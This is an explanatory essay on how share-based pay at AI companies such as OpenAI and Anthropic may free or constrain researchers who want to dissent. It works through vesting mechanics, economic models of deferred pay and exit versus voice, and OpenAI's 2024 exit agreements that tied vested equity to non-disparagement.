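# Whether vested wealth frees AI researchers to dissent or binds them

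## How AI researchers are paid in shares, and two claims about the effect on dissent

Researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems take much of their pay in shares, or in rights to get shares later. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made many of these grants when they were far smaller. Investors now value each company at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and much of their staff is rich, at least on paper. Some of these people think the technology they work on is dangerous, or that their employer handles it badly.

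People disagree about whether the money helps researchers voice dissent. One view is that it lets them quit, criticise their employer or pay for independent work. The other is that it keeps them quiet, because so much of it depends on staying in the job and on good terms with their employer. Both views depend on details of share pay that few people outside the industry encounter.

### From offer letter to cash

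Share pay begins with a grant, which is a promise in the offer letter of a certain number of shares or rights to shares. The employee comes to own them gradually as she stays at the company, a process called vesting. Usually nothing vests until she has stayed for a minimum time, called the cliff. According to Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, the standard at start-ups is four years of vesting with a one-year cliff. After the cliff, the rest vests monthly or quarterly.

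Grants come in several forms. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share that costs the employee nothing when it vests. An option is a right to buy a share later at a set price, normally the price on the day of the grant, so it has value only if the share rises. For years OpenAI used its own profit participation units, which were claims on future profits. Their payout was capped at ten times their original value, so a $2 million grant could pay out at most $20 million. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means* that the company planned in 2025 to swap these units for ordinary stock, which has no cap. An Anthropic employee may hold options, RSUs, shares or a mix, according to a wealth adviser's brochure, Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026).

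Ruth, an invented researcher, joins a private AI company. Her offer letter grants her 48,000 options to buy shares at $10 each, the share price that day, vesting over 48 months with a one-year cliff. If she leaves in month eleven, she keeps none of them. At the end of month twelve, 12,000 options vest at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that.

By the end of her second year, 24,000 of Ruth's options have vested and investors are paying $110 a share. Each option is worth $100, so she has $2.4 million, but she cannot spend it because a private company's shares have no public market and the company usually decides who may sell and when. The company then organises a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, and lets her sell a quarter of what has vested. She turns 6,000 options into shares and sells them immediately for a gain of $600,000, of which she keeps $360,000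 after tax at a round 40%.

A year later the company lists on the stock exchange at $210 a share, making each of Ruth's options worth $200. She has 30,000 vested options left and another 12,000 still to vest. There is now a market for her shares, but insiders are normally subject to a lock-up, often of about six months, during which they may sell little or nothing. Ruth's company allows staff to sell a tenth of their vested holdings on the first day.

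In the United States, an RSU is generally taxed as income when the employee receives the share, and an option is often taxed when she exercises it by buying the share at the set price. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, notes that staff at companies that stay private for years may therefore owe tax before they can sell any shares to pay it.

Employees who leave may have to give up vested options, because many plans allow about 90 days to exercise them. Suppose Ruth's plan has that rule and she quits on the day of the listing. Exercising all 30,000 options would cost her $300,000 for the shares and about $2.4 million in tax. She has far less cash than that, and the deadline would pass before the lock-up ended, so she couldn't sell shares to raise the money. Unless the company extends the deadline or accepts some of the shares as payment, she has to give up some of the options she has already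 earned.

### Four states of wealth

A newspaper would put Ruth's fortune on listing day at about $8.8 million. That figure adds together money in four quite different states.

| State | What Ruth holds | Worth before further tax | If she resigns that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Cash from the tender offer | $360,000 | She keeps it |
| Vested and saleable | 3,000 options | $600,000 | She keeps it if she exercises in time |
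| Vested but not yet saleable, or revocable | 27,000 options | $5.4 million | She keeps it on paper, subject to deadlines, the share price and the company's terms |
| Unvested | 12,000 options | $2.4 million | She loses it |

About 4% of the total is money she can spend and her employer cannot take away. Including the shares she could sell that day raises the figure to 11%.

The third row covers shares that nobody may sell yet and shares that the company keeps some power to cancel or exclude from future sales. They share a row because in both cases the employee has done the work but still depends on the company for the money. The best-known example of revocable shares comes from OpenAI, whose exit agreements until 2024 put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to promise silence.

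The fortunes reported in headlines contain the same mixture. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its staff then held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the listing price, the options were worth roughly $144 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the other awards at least $91 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) divides a similar total, $232 billion, among 5,300 employees, which gives about $44 million each.

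Few employees hold as much as the average, because a few hundred early hires pull it up. Cameron cites an outside estimate that at most 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which leaves close to half the staff below that amount. The total also includes both vested and unvested awards, and under the sale rules employees had to wait to sell most of their vested shares.

### Vesting terms at the leading companies

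AI companies have been shortening the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, and in December 2025 it told staff that it would drop the cliff altogether (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. The motive was competition for staff. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on share pay in 2025.

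OpenAI has ended its vesting cliff, so new hires' shares now start to vest from their first day, but they do not get cash any sooner. The company makes staff wait two years before they can sell, according to American Bazaar, an online news outlet relaying the Wall Street Journal.

Longer-serving staff, by contrast, have been able to sell shares. In the October 2025 sale, about 600 people sold an average of $11 million each, and up to 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the company bought back another $7 billion of shares from employees in August 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. Two OpenAI researchers can therefore have similar wealth on paper even though one has at least $10 million in cash and the other has only a salary.

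Anthropic still had a six-month vesting cliff in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that month over the dangers of AI after four months at the company. He described the rule in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Under that rule, someone who joined in July 2026 had no vested shares in November but still counted towards the $44 million average.

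Google and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, so their researchers can sell shares more or less as they vest, except when company rules forbid trading, and the third state of wealth hardly exists there. Both companies have also offered AI researchers large grants on accelerated schedules, which some recipients could turn into cash within months, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Those terms are for sought-after individuals, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer at either company gets. The value of a Google researcher's shares also depends on advertising and much else besides AI, so criticism of the AI work is less likely to lower it than it would be at Anthropic.

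### Four acts of dissent

"Dissent" can mean objecting inside the company, resigning in protest, criticising it in public, or reporting it to a regulator. These forms of dissent put different money at risk.

An employee who objects internally keeps her job, and her shares continue to vest. But she risks being dismissed, which would end the vesting, and losing the goodwill of the managers who decide on her next grant. Before the cliff, she risks the whole grant. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it dropped its own cliff. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). According to Nusca, the reasoning was that people would no longer fear losing their jobs before their first shares arrived. Simo presumably had bold projects in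 mind, not complaints about safety, but an employee who fears dismissal has the same reason to avoid both. Internal objection sometimes succeeds, and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, drawing on internal messages.

Researchers who resign are certain to lose their unvested grant on their last day, and if they have options, the deadline to exercise them starts to run. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

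A current employee who publicly criticizes the company risks being fired and losing her unvested shares. A former employee has no unvested shares left to lose, so any pressure on her has to come through shares she has earned but cannot sell, and the company may control whether she ever can. Even without a contractual penalty, her shares lose value if her criticism persuades investors or regulators.

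Reporting to a regulator seems the least risky way to dissent, since the report can stay confidential and the law forbids retaliation for some kinds of report. If the employer finds out and retaliates anyway, the researcher first loses their unvested shares. Recovering them may take years of litigation without a salary, which only someone with liquid wealth can afford.

### The two claims

The argument that wealth frees researchers to dissent is strongest when the wealth is in cash. Most employees keep quiet because they need their next pay cheque, but a researcher with $10 million in the bank does not need one. She can hire a lawyer and turn down any job that requires her silence. If nobody in the industry will employ her again, she can work unpaid or pay others to do the work. Her employer cannot take back the money from shares she has already sold. Further millions would also change her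 life much less than the first few did, so the threat of losing them ought to deter her less.

Axios observes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested, which fits this claim. On the morning of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo (2026) asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how the new fortunes would affect the company's hold on its staff. Neither source asserts the claim, and an exodus would not in itself be dissent, because employees who cash out can leave quietly.

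The argument that wealth binds researchers is about the shares they have yet to receive. These act as golden handcuffs, and the incentive to stay grows as the company succeeds. At the tender offer Ruth had 24,000 unvested options worth $2.4 million. A year later she had half as many, but they were still worth $2.4 million because the value of each option had doubled from $100 to $200. A new grant each year would raise the total again. On this view there is never a good moment to leave, and the cost of leaving is highest at the fastest-growing companies, which may well be where a warning matters most. Vested shares also bind people to some extent, because those who hold them gain when the share price rises. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is marketing, and his answer implies that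 colleagues who still hold shares do have something to gain.

His own case is inconclusive. He gave up a grant that was two months from vesting, so unvested shares do not keep everyone from leaving. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and a supporter of the first claim could say that this equity allowed him to leave.

Researchers are also freer to leave when another company will make up the shares they lose. In January 2026 three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up valued at $12 billion, left for OpenAI, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. That freedom is of little use to a dissenter, because although a rival laboratory may well make up the lost shares of a researcher who wants to build the same thing elsewhere, it has much less reason to do so for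 one who thinks that all the laboratories are reckless.

Employers seem to expect cash to make people stay. Wilson, writing for personnel managers, describes tender offers as a way to keep staff who are tired of holding wealth they cannot use. If that is right, cash may make staff content more often than it makes them independent or afraid.

The timing of departures is a weak test of the two claims because both predict more dissent after a tender offer or the end of a lock-up, the first because people have gained their independence and the second because a restraint has been removed. A better test is to compare two colleagues with the same cash and very different unvested grants. If only the first claim is true, they should be equally willing to speak, but if the second is true, the one with more left to vest should be less willing.

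## What economic theory predicts about wealth, deferred pay and speaking out

Economists have studied for fifty years how the prospect of losing money changes what employees do, mostly with bribery and slacking in mind. Employers can also use the threat of such losses to discourage dissent, so the same models apply with some adjustment.

### Pay as a bond

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can keep police officers and inspectors honest. Their answer was to make the job worth more than the alternatives, so that anyone who takes a bribe puts something valuable at risk. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the model in a few lines. An officer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers him a bribe b. With probability p his superiors catch him, and he drops to v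 without the bribe. Otherwise he keeps both the bribe and the wage. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive to him when

w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), or w − v = b(1 − p)/p.

If an officer is offered a $10,000 bribe and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, his job has to pay $40,000 more than his next best one to deter him from taking it. The government can recover that premium by charging him the same sum to take the job. The fee is a bond, which he forfeits if he misbehaves.

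An unvested grant works much like a bond, but an officer caught taking a bribe loses the bribe, whereas a researcher's warning stays published even if the company fires her. Let s be what speaking is worth to her, F what she would forfeit, and p the chance that the company both identifies and punishes her. She stays silent if pF is at least s, or equivalently if F is at least s/p. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, derive the same condition for workers tempted to slack.

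For public criticism, p may be close to 1, so a forfeit equal to s is enough to silence her. For a confidential report with a one-in-ten chance of exposure and punishment, the forfeit has to be ten times as large. Unvested pay should therefore deter open letters much more than quiet reports to a regulator, and a company that punishes open letters may get more of the quiet reports. Olken found a similar shift in an experiment on road projects in Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of missing spending from about 28% to 19%, but officials' relatives then got more of the project jobs, and the auditors did not check who was hired.

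Another study in the same lecture suggests that the amount a person stands to lose matters little by itself. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky followed public hospitals in Buenos Aires through a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices for identical supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months, then rose part of the way back as monitoring slackened. Better-paid purchasing officers got significantly lower prices only in that later period, when detection was possible but less likely than at the height of the crackdown. By analogy, a large grant should keep a researcher quiet only if she thinks her employer might actually take it away.

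Akerlof and Katz make the strong assumption that firms never dismiss anyone who has done nothing wrong. Olken notes that high entry fees would tempt a government to fire people without cause and keep the money. At an AI company, the employer also decides what counts as wrong. The model applies equally to a researcher who sold trade secrets and one who warned the public about a dangerous product.

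Employers face some limits on how harshly they can punish. In the simplest theory, the cheapest policy is to monitor very little and punish very heavily, yet real firms spend a lot on monitoring. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz, Lang and colleagues find two explanations most plausible: the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts, and harsh punishment damages morale. Both would apply to a company that took away a critic's shares while her colleagues watched.

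### Wages that arrive late

In Edward Lazear's 1979 model, a worker about to retire has little to lose from dismissal. Lazear (1986) explains in *Incentive Contracts* that the firm can deal with this by paying young workers less than they produce and old workers more, with a pension that depends on good conduct. Over a whole career, the worker is paid what he has produced. Because the last years are so well paid, he would stay on too long, so the firm needs a compulsory retirement age.

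A worker with deferred pay has the most to lose shortly before the big payments arrive and very little afterwards. A potential dissenter should therefore be quietest late in her career and freest to speak out right after she is paid.

Akerlof and Katz use the term "trust fund" for the pay a firm has held back from a worker, and point out that a new recruit doesn't have one. Suppose slacking is worth $2,000 a month to a worker and the firm catches 5% of slackers each month. The fund must reach $40,000 before the threat of losing it deters him. If the firm holds back $1,000 a month, that takes more than three years. To deter him from the first day, the firm has to promise a premium on top of the market wage.

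A grant of restricted stock units is closer to that premium. The employee could lose all of it on the first day, and each vesting date reduces the amount still at risk. If the share price is steady, the grant binds newcomers most and binds them less over time, which is the opposite of Lazear's pattern. A rising price or a new grant restores the effect.

The full value of an unvested grant overstates what a researcher loses by leaving, because some of it is pay for work she has yet to do. Akerlof and Katz measure the loss against what she could earn elsewhere. If she gives up $2 million and a rival pays her $1.5 million for the same period, she loses $500,000. They also allow for the stigma of dismissal, which can restrain a worker even without deferred pay. A dissenter no laboratory will hire loses the grant and much of her future earnings.

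### Shares and rival offers

Neither model explains why companies defer pay in the form of shares. The usual explanation, that owning shares makes people work harder for the company, is a poor one for ordinary employees because their own work barely changes what their shares are worth. In an example from Stanford GSB (2001), a recent business graduate at a multibillion-dollar company creates $1 million of value for its shareholders, but his own options might gain less than a dollar.

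Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, gives another reason for paying employees in shares. He assumes that changing pay contracts is costly and that employees' outside offers rise and fall with their own firm's performance. In a boom, rivals offer staff more and last year's salary falls behind, but shares also gain value, so total pay keeps up without a new negotiation.

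A boom in share prices raises the cost of leaving the industry more than the cost of moving to a rival, because the rival's offer rises too. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares, a rival would pay her $1.8 million over the same period, and a campaign group would pay her $0.3 million. Moving to the rival would cost her $0.2 million, and moving to the campaign group would cost her $1.7 million. If a boom then doubled the value of the shares and the rival's offer, those costs would rise to $0.4 million and $3.7 million. Unvested shares can therefore give a dissenter who wants to leave the industry a strong financial reason to stay, even if they give a colleague considering a rival only a weak one. A crash would weaken the dissenter's reason to stay, because her shares would lose value while the campaign group's offer stayed the same.

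In *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Erik Lie and Tingting Que describe their test of whether firms grant options to retain staff. Courts in some US states had adopted a doctrine that lets a firm stop a former employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably reveal its trade secrets. If firms grant options partly to keep secrets from leaving with staff, they should grant fewer once courts offer that protection. Between 1992 and 2005, firms granted fewer options to both executives and ordinary employees after courts adopted the doctrine, and the drop was larger at research-heavy firms. When Florida, Michigan and Texas abandoned the doctrine, grants to ordinary employees rose. AI companies are research-heavy and many have rivals nearby, so they would have good reason to make large unvested grants even if their managers had never considered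 dissent.

Paying employees in shares may also affect who joins. Oyer and Schaefer (2004) consider this sorting, alongside incentives and retention, in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* Options presumably appeal most to people who think highly of the company's prospects. If those people are also less worried about its products, a finding that employees with large shareholdings complain less would not prove that the shares had silenced them.

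### When wealth outgrows the stake

Akerlof and Katz treat a lost dollar as equally painful to everyone. The claim that wealth frees researchers requires the opposite assumption, that a given loss hurts less as people get richer. A common way to write this down is logarithmic utility, in which doubling a person's wealth always adds the same amount to her well-being. A researcher with liquid wealth W who loses an unvested grant U then bears a cost of

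ln(W + U) − ln(W) = ln(1 + U/W).

| Liquid wealth (W) | Unvested grant (U) | Cost of losing the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $2 million | 2.40 |
| $2 million | $2 million | 0.69 |
| $20 million | $2 million | 0.10 |
| $20 million | $20 million | 0.69 |

A value of 0.69 corresponds to losing half of one's wealth. The same $2 million grant matters about 25 times as much to the researcher with $0.2 million as to the one with $20 million, which is the strongest case for the first claim. In the last row, however, the grant grows in proportion to the researcher's wealth. She is ten times richer than the researcher with $2 million but just as reluctant to leave. Under this formula only the ratio of U to W matters, so wealth frees her only if it grows faster than the amount still at stake.

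A rising share price can offset the effect of vesting, as it does for Ruth, the invented researcher with $360,000 in cash. Her unvested options were worth $2.4 million both at the tender offer and a year later, so losing them would have reduced her utility by 2.04 each time. If the share price hadn't changed, a year of vesting would have lowered that loss to 1.47. The result also depends heavily on what counts as wealth. If Ruth's $6 million of vested options count as cash, the loss on listing day is only 0.32. She can't spend most of them yet, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

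Future earnings matter at least as much. Suppose the researcher with $0.2 million in savings could earn another $5 million elsewhere over the rest of her career. If we count that as part of her wealth, losing the grant lowers her utility by 0.33 instead of 2.40. But if speaking out makes her unemployable, she loses both the grant and the future earnings, and her utility falls by 3.58. For young researchers with valuable skills, the threat to their careers may well matter more than the threat to their shares.

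The constant 0.69 also depends on utility being logarithmic. If well-being levels off faster than a logarithm, as with the utility function −1/W (W in millions of dollars), losing a grant equal to one's wealth lowers utility by 0.25 at $2 million and 0.025 at $20 million. Wealth then frees people even when their grants grow in proportion to it. If well-being levels off more slowly, as with a square root, the loss grows with wealth and richer researchers are more tightly bound. Economists have no settled measurement of whether AI researchers' well-being levels off faster or more slowly than a logarithm.

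### Shares already earned

Vested shares are safe from ordinary forfeiture, but their price can fall. If a researcher has $2 million in cash and $18 million in vested shares, a 20% drop in the share price reduces her wealth from $20 million to $16.4 million. Her log utility falls by about 0.20, which is about twice the fall for someone with $20 million in cash who loses a $2 million grant.

Her own criticism is unlikely to cause a 20% fall, which would erase about $170 billion of OpenAI's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Lie and Que call the effect of an ordinary employee's behaviour on firm value trivial, but they have everyday work in mind. A disclosure that led a regulator to block a product could do far more damage. Yet even if she had a 1% chance of causing the full 20% fall, her expected loss would be only 0.2% of the value of her shares. A researcher who worries about the share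 price has more reason to worry on her colleagues' behalf, since a fall of just 0.1% would wipe out $852 million across all shareholders.

If the company can cancel her shares or stop her from ever selling them, her criticism could reduce her wealth from $20 million to $2 million, a loss of 2.30 in log utility, even if it has no effect on the market.

This arithmetic assumes that she makes up her mind about the danger before she considers the money. But someone with $18 million at stake in the company may find the reassuring arguments more convincing.

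### Critics who stay

In the bond and deferred-wage models, the alternative to misconduct is silence. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) instead examines how people who dislike what an organisation is doing choose between leaving (exit) and trying to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave. Hirschman generally assumed that people without such loyalty lose nothing by leaving, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money.

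A researcher with unvested shares often loses more by resigning than by objecting internally. If her grant equals her liquid wealth, resigning is certain to lower her log utility by 0.69. Objecting internally lowers it that much only if the company dismisses her for it, so with a 10% chance of dismissal the expected loss is 0.07. Unvested shares may therefore give a critic a reason to stay and argue, but at a company that readily fires people for arguing, they give her a reason to keep quiet.

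Wealth that lets critics leave can weaken dissent inside the company. Imagine a team of 100 in which 20 people would object to a risky product launch. A tender offer makes them rich, and 15 of the 20 resign. Objectors now make up about one in seventeen of the team instead of one in five, and the next launch meets less resistance. The public may well be better off if the 15 publish what they know, but if they retire quietly, the company has lost most of its critics and nobody outside has learned anything.

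An employer can also pay a worker to leave. In work on pensions, Lazear treats the higher pension values that firms offer for early retirement as severance pay, used to buy workers out. An AI company could similarly buy out a troublesome researcher by letting her unvested shares vest when she leaves.

Deferred pay that keeps a critic at a company also weakens her bargaining position. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, exit and voice are both costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent exit by changing policy. When they do, people who use their voice get a share of the total gain. Suppose Ruth wants an extra safety test that would cost $1 million, and replacing her would cost the company $5 million. If her managers believe she will otherwise resign, they save $4 million by agreeing. If they know that resigning would cost her $2.4 million, they may decide that she is bluffing.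 Money in the bank makes her threat more believable, but it also makes her more likely to carry it out. By this reasoning, the most effective internal critic is someone who stays even though she could easily afford to leave.

### Habits, losses and causes

The logarithmic formula treats all of a researcher's cash as available to cushion a loss. But people who get rich often buy bigger houses and choose expensive schools, and those commitments are hard to undo. Suppose she has $5 million in cash but has committed $4 million of it. If she loses a $2 million grant, the formula puts the loss at 0.34 when it counts the whole $5 million, and at 1.10 when it counts only the $1 million she has free. The first claim is therefore much weaker if spending rises as fast as income. It applies best to researchers who got rich without spending more.

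Loss aversion is a more basic difficulty. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. If a researcher already thinks of her $2 million grant as hers, resigning feels like losing $2 million. In the simplest version of the theory, that loss feels the same whether she has $2 million or $20 million in the bank, so the large differences in the table disappear. But reference points can shift. Someone who spends months planning to resign may stop thinking of the grant as hers long before she resigns, and a recent recruit may never have thought of it that way. Jacob Coxon's short stay at Anthropic may have made his grant easier to give up.

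Researchers may also have motives other than money. A purely selfish researcher would rarely speak out at any level of wealth, because she would bear the whole burden while everyone shared the benefit of safer AI. People do speak out, so they must value it for other reasons. Hirschman later argued that he had underrated voice for this kind of reason, and that its burden can become a benefit. Taking part in a cause can be worthwhile in itself, even to someone who expects to lose.

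In the table's terms, a researcher who values speaking at 3 will give up a $2 million grant to speak out with only $0.2 million in savings, while one who values it at 0.05 will stay quiet even with $20 million. Savings change the decision for people between these extremes. Someone who values speaking at 0.5 stays quiet and keeps the grant if she has $2 million saved, but speaks out and gives it up if she has $20 million.

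## Contracts that made shares conditional on silence

Until May 2024, an employee who left OpenAI could lose all her vested equity, which is supposed to be hers to keep, unless she promised never to criticise the company.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) made the arrangement public. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and outsiders wondered why former employees said so little. Piper had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and believed that he had given up his equity.

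### The papers a departing employee received

OpenAI's staff held units issued through a holding company called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims, a promise not to sue over anything that had happened up to then. If they did not sign, their units fell to zero, including the vested ones. Employers often ask for such a release, usually in return for severance pay. But this one had to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", which allowed OpenAI to add other promises, as it did.

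OpenAI's exit papers from 2024 consist of the release and a letter repeating the 60-day deadline. An employee who signs keeps her vested units and gets nothing else. She agrees not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. She must also keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, and she is liable if any of them talks. If OpenAI establishes a breach, it can claim damages and legal fees and take back the units.

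An employee who refused to sign the release stood to lose her vested units within weeks, and one who signed could still lose them if she ever criticised the company. An ordinary grant stops restraining an employee once it vests, but under the release the risk of losing vested units had no end date.

The release left former employees one way to dissent, which was to give information to state and federal agencies, although they gave up any money an agency might recover on their behalf. They risked losing their units if they criticised OpenAI in public.

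OpenAI gave departing employees little time to decide. The holding company's rules allowed 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if not signed within seven. In a second story for Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, Piper described two people who asked for another week or two to get advice. A company representative warned one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". Piper reported that most former employees gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told her that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

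The holding company's rules also let OpenAI cancel all of a member's units, vested or not, if it removed her after deciding in good faith that her continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. It could buy a former employee's units at fair market value at any time, even if she didn't want to sell.

Former employees had reason to worry about a forced sale at market value. With each grant, they had sent the US tax authority a document giving its fair market value as $0, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Some asked whether OpenAI could use the same figure to take their units without paying. The company replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

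### Exclusion from share sales

Piper reported in Vox that one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. In later documents, OpenAI stopped warning that he would lose his units and instead warned that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged.

For shares in a private company, that comes close to cancellation. He would still own the units, and their value might rise, but he could not transfer them without the company's consent. Tender offers were the only practical way to sell them before a stock market listing, which might be years away. The holding company's rules let OpenAI's management set the size, date and price of each tender offer and choose who could sell. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could therefore make the equity conditional on signing and still say truthfully that it had never clawed any back.

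Even former employees who had signed could sell no more than $2 million each in at least two tender offers, while current staff could sell $10 million. Their turn to sell also usually came months later. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official sales, and had to sell privately to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

Suppose an employee had $10 million in vested units at a constant price. She could sell everything in one tender offer if she stayed at OpenAI but would need five if she left, and the company aimed to hold about one a year. This limit applied to everyone who left, including those who had no complaint, so it gave employees a financial reason to stay even though they had already earned the units. It would have hurt a dissenter most in her first years outside, when she might have no salary and would need cash for lawyers or independent work.

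OpenAI told staff that it handled former employees' sales separately to avoid delaying sales by current employees. It excluded people at competitors because the law requires everyone in a tender offer to get the same information, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. These are plausible reasons for separate sales, but they do less to explain why former employees' limit was one-fifth of current employees'. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from the only private company to do so.

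### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after Piper's first story. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, apologised, and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

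The signatures make this account harder to accept. Altman signed the holding company's agreement on 10 April 2023, and his is the only name on its signature page. The clause that cut units to zero is on page 51, so he may have signed without reading that far. Kwon has less excuse. He and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, signed the exit letter, a short document that says plainly that an employee must sign a release to keep her vested units. The release went out in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. These documents show that senior executives approved the terms, but they do not settle what Altman knew.

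Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, later accused Sam Altman of lying to staff about these contracts. Markov made the accusation in a declaration supporting a brief that twelve former employees asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Fortune (2025) covered that April. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions, so the judge did not assess Markov's claim.

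### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told its former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released most former employees from that clause, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Such terms probably went to senior people who could bargain for them, and who may also know the most.

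The messages releasing former employees were less consistent than the announcement suggested. Former employees compared them in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. In some, OpenAI stated that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, while at least one lifted only the bans on criticism and on recruiting OpenAI's staff. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so she was not sure whether an email from the company had any force.

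In June OpenAI also changed its rules on who could sell, as described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Before June 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit for current staff | $10 million in at least two tender offers | Same limit for everyone |
| Sales limit for former staff | $2 million in the same offers | Same limit for everyone |
| Former staff at competitors | Private sales only | Same terms as other former staff |
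| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |
| If people want to sell more than investors will buy | Current staff usually sold months earlier | Current staff have priority |

Under the terms in the last row, former employees are still worse off when demand is short. The new policy did not mention the rounds in which current employees could donate vested equity to charity, with tax benefits, which mattered to anyone who wanted to pay for independent work after leaving. OpenAI later opened donations to former employees, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

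OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about share sales. Its December 2024 tender offer was open to former employees, and Fortune (2024) noted that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees were again among the planned sellers in August 2025. Some politicians wanted more than the company's word. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman in August 2024 about protection for whistleblowers and raised the possibility of federal intervention.

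### Terms at other AI companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, but the people who signed them had much less money at stake. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic began removing these terms on 1 June 2024, two weeks after Piper's first story, and told people who had signed that they could disclose having done so. Like OpenAI, it kept its mutual agreements in force.

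If an employee with $5 million in vested shares and a $100,000 severance offer refused to promise silence, she would lose the $100,000 under Anthropic's old terms and the $5 million under OpenAI's. But some of Anthropic's agreements were secret too, so outsiders had the same trouble telling whether a former employee was content or had promised to keep quiet.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed that October, describes a new class of stock for employees other than the founders, which the company would authorise once the offering was complete. The stock would carry votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights, so an employee who used it to vote against management would put no money at risk through the shares themselves.

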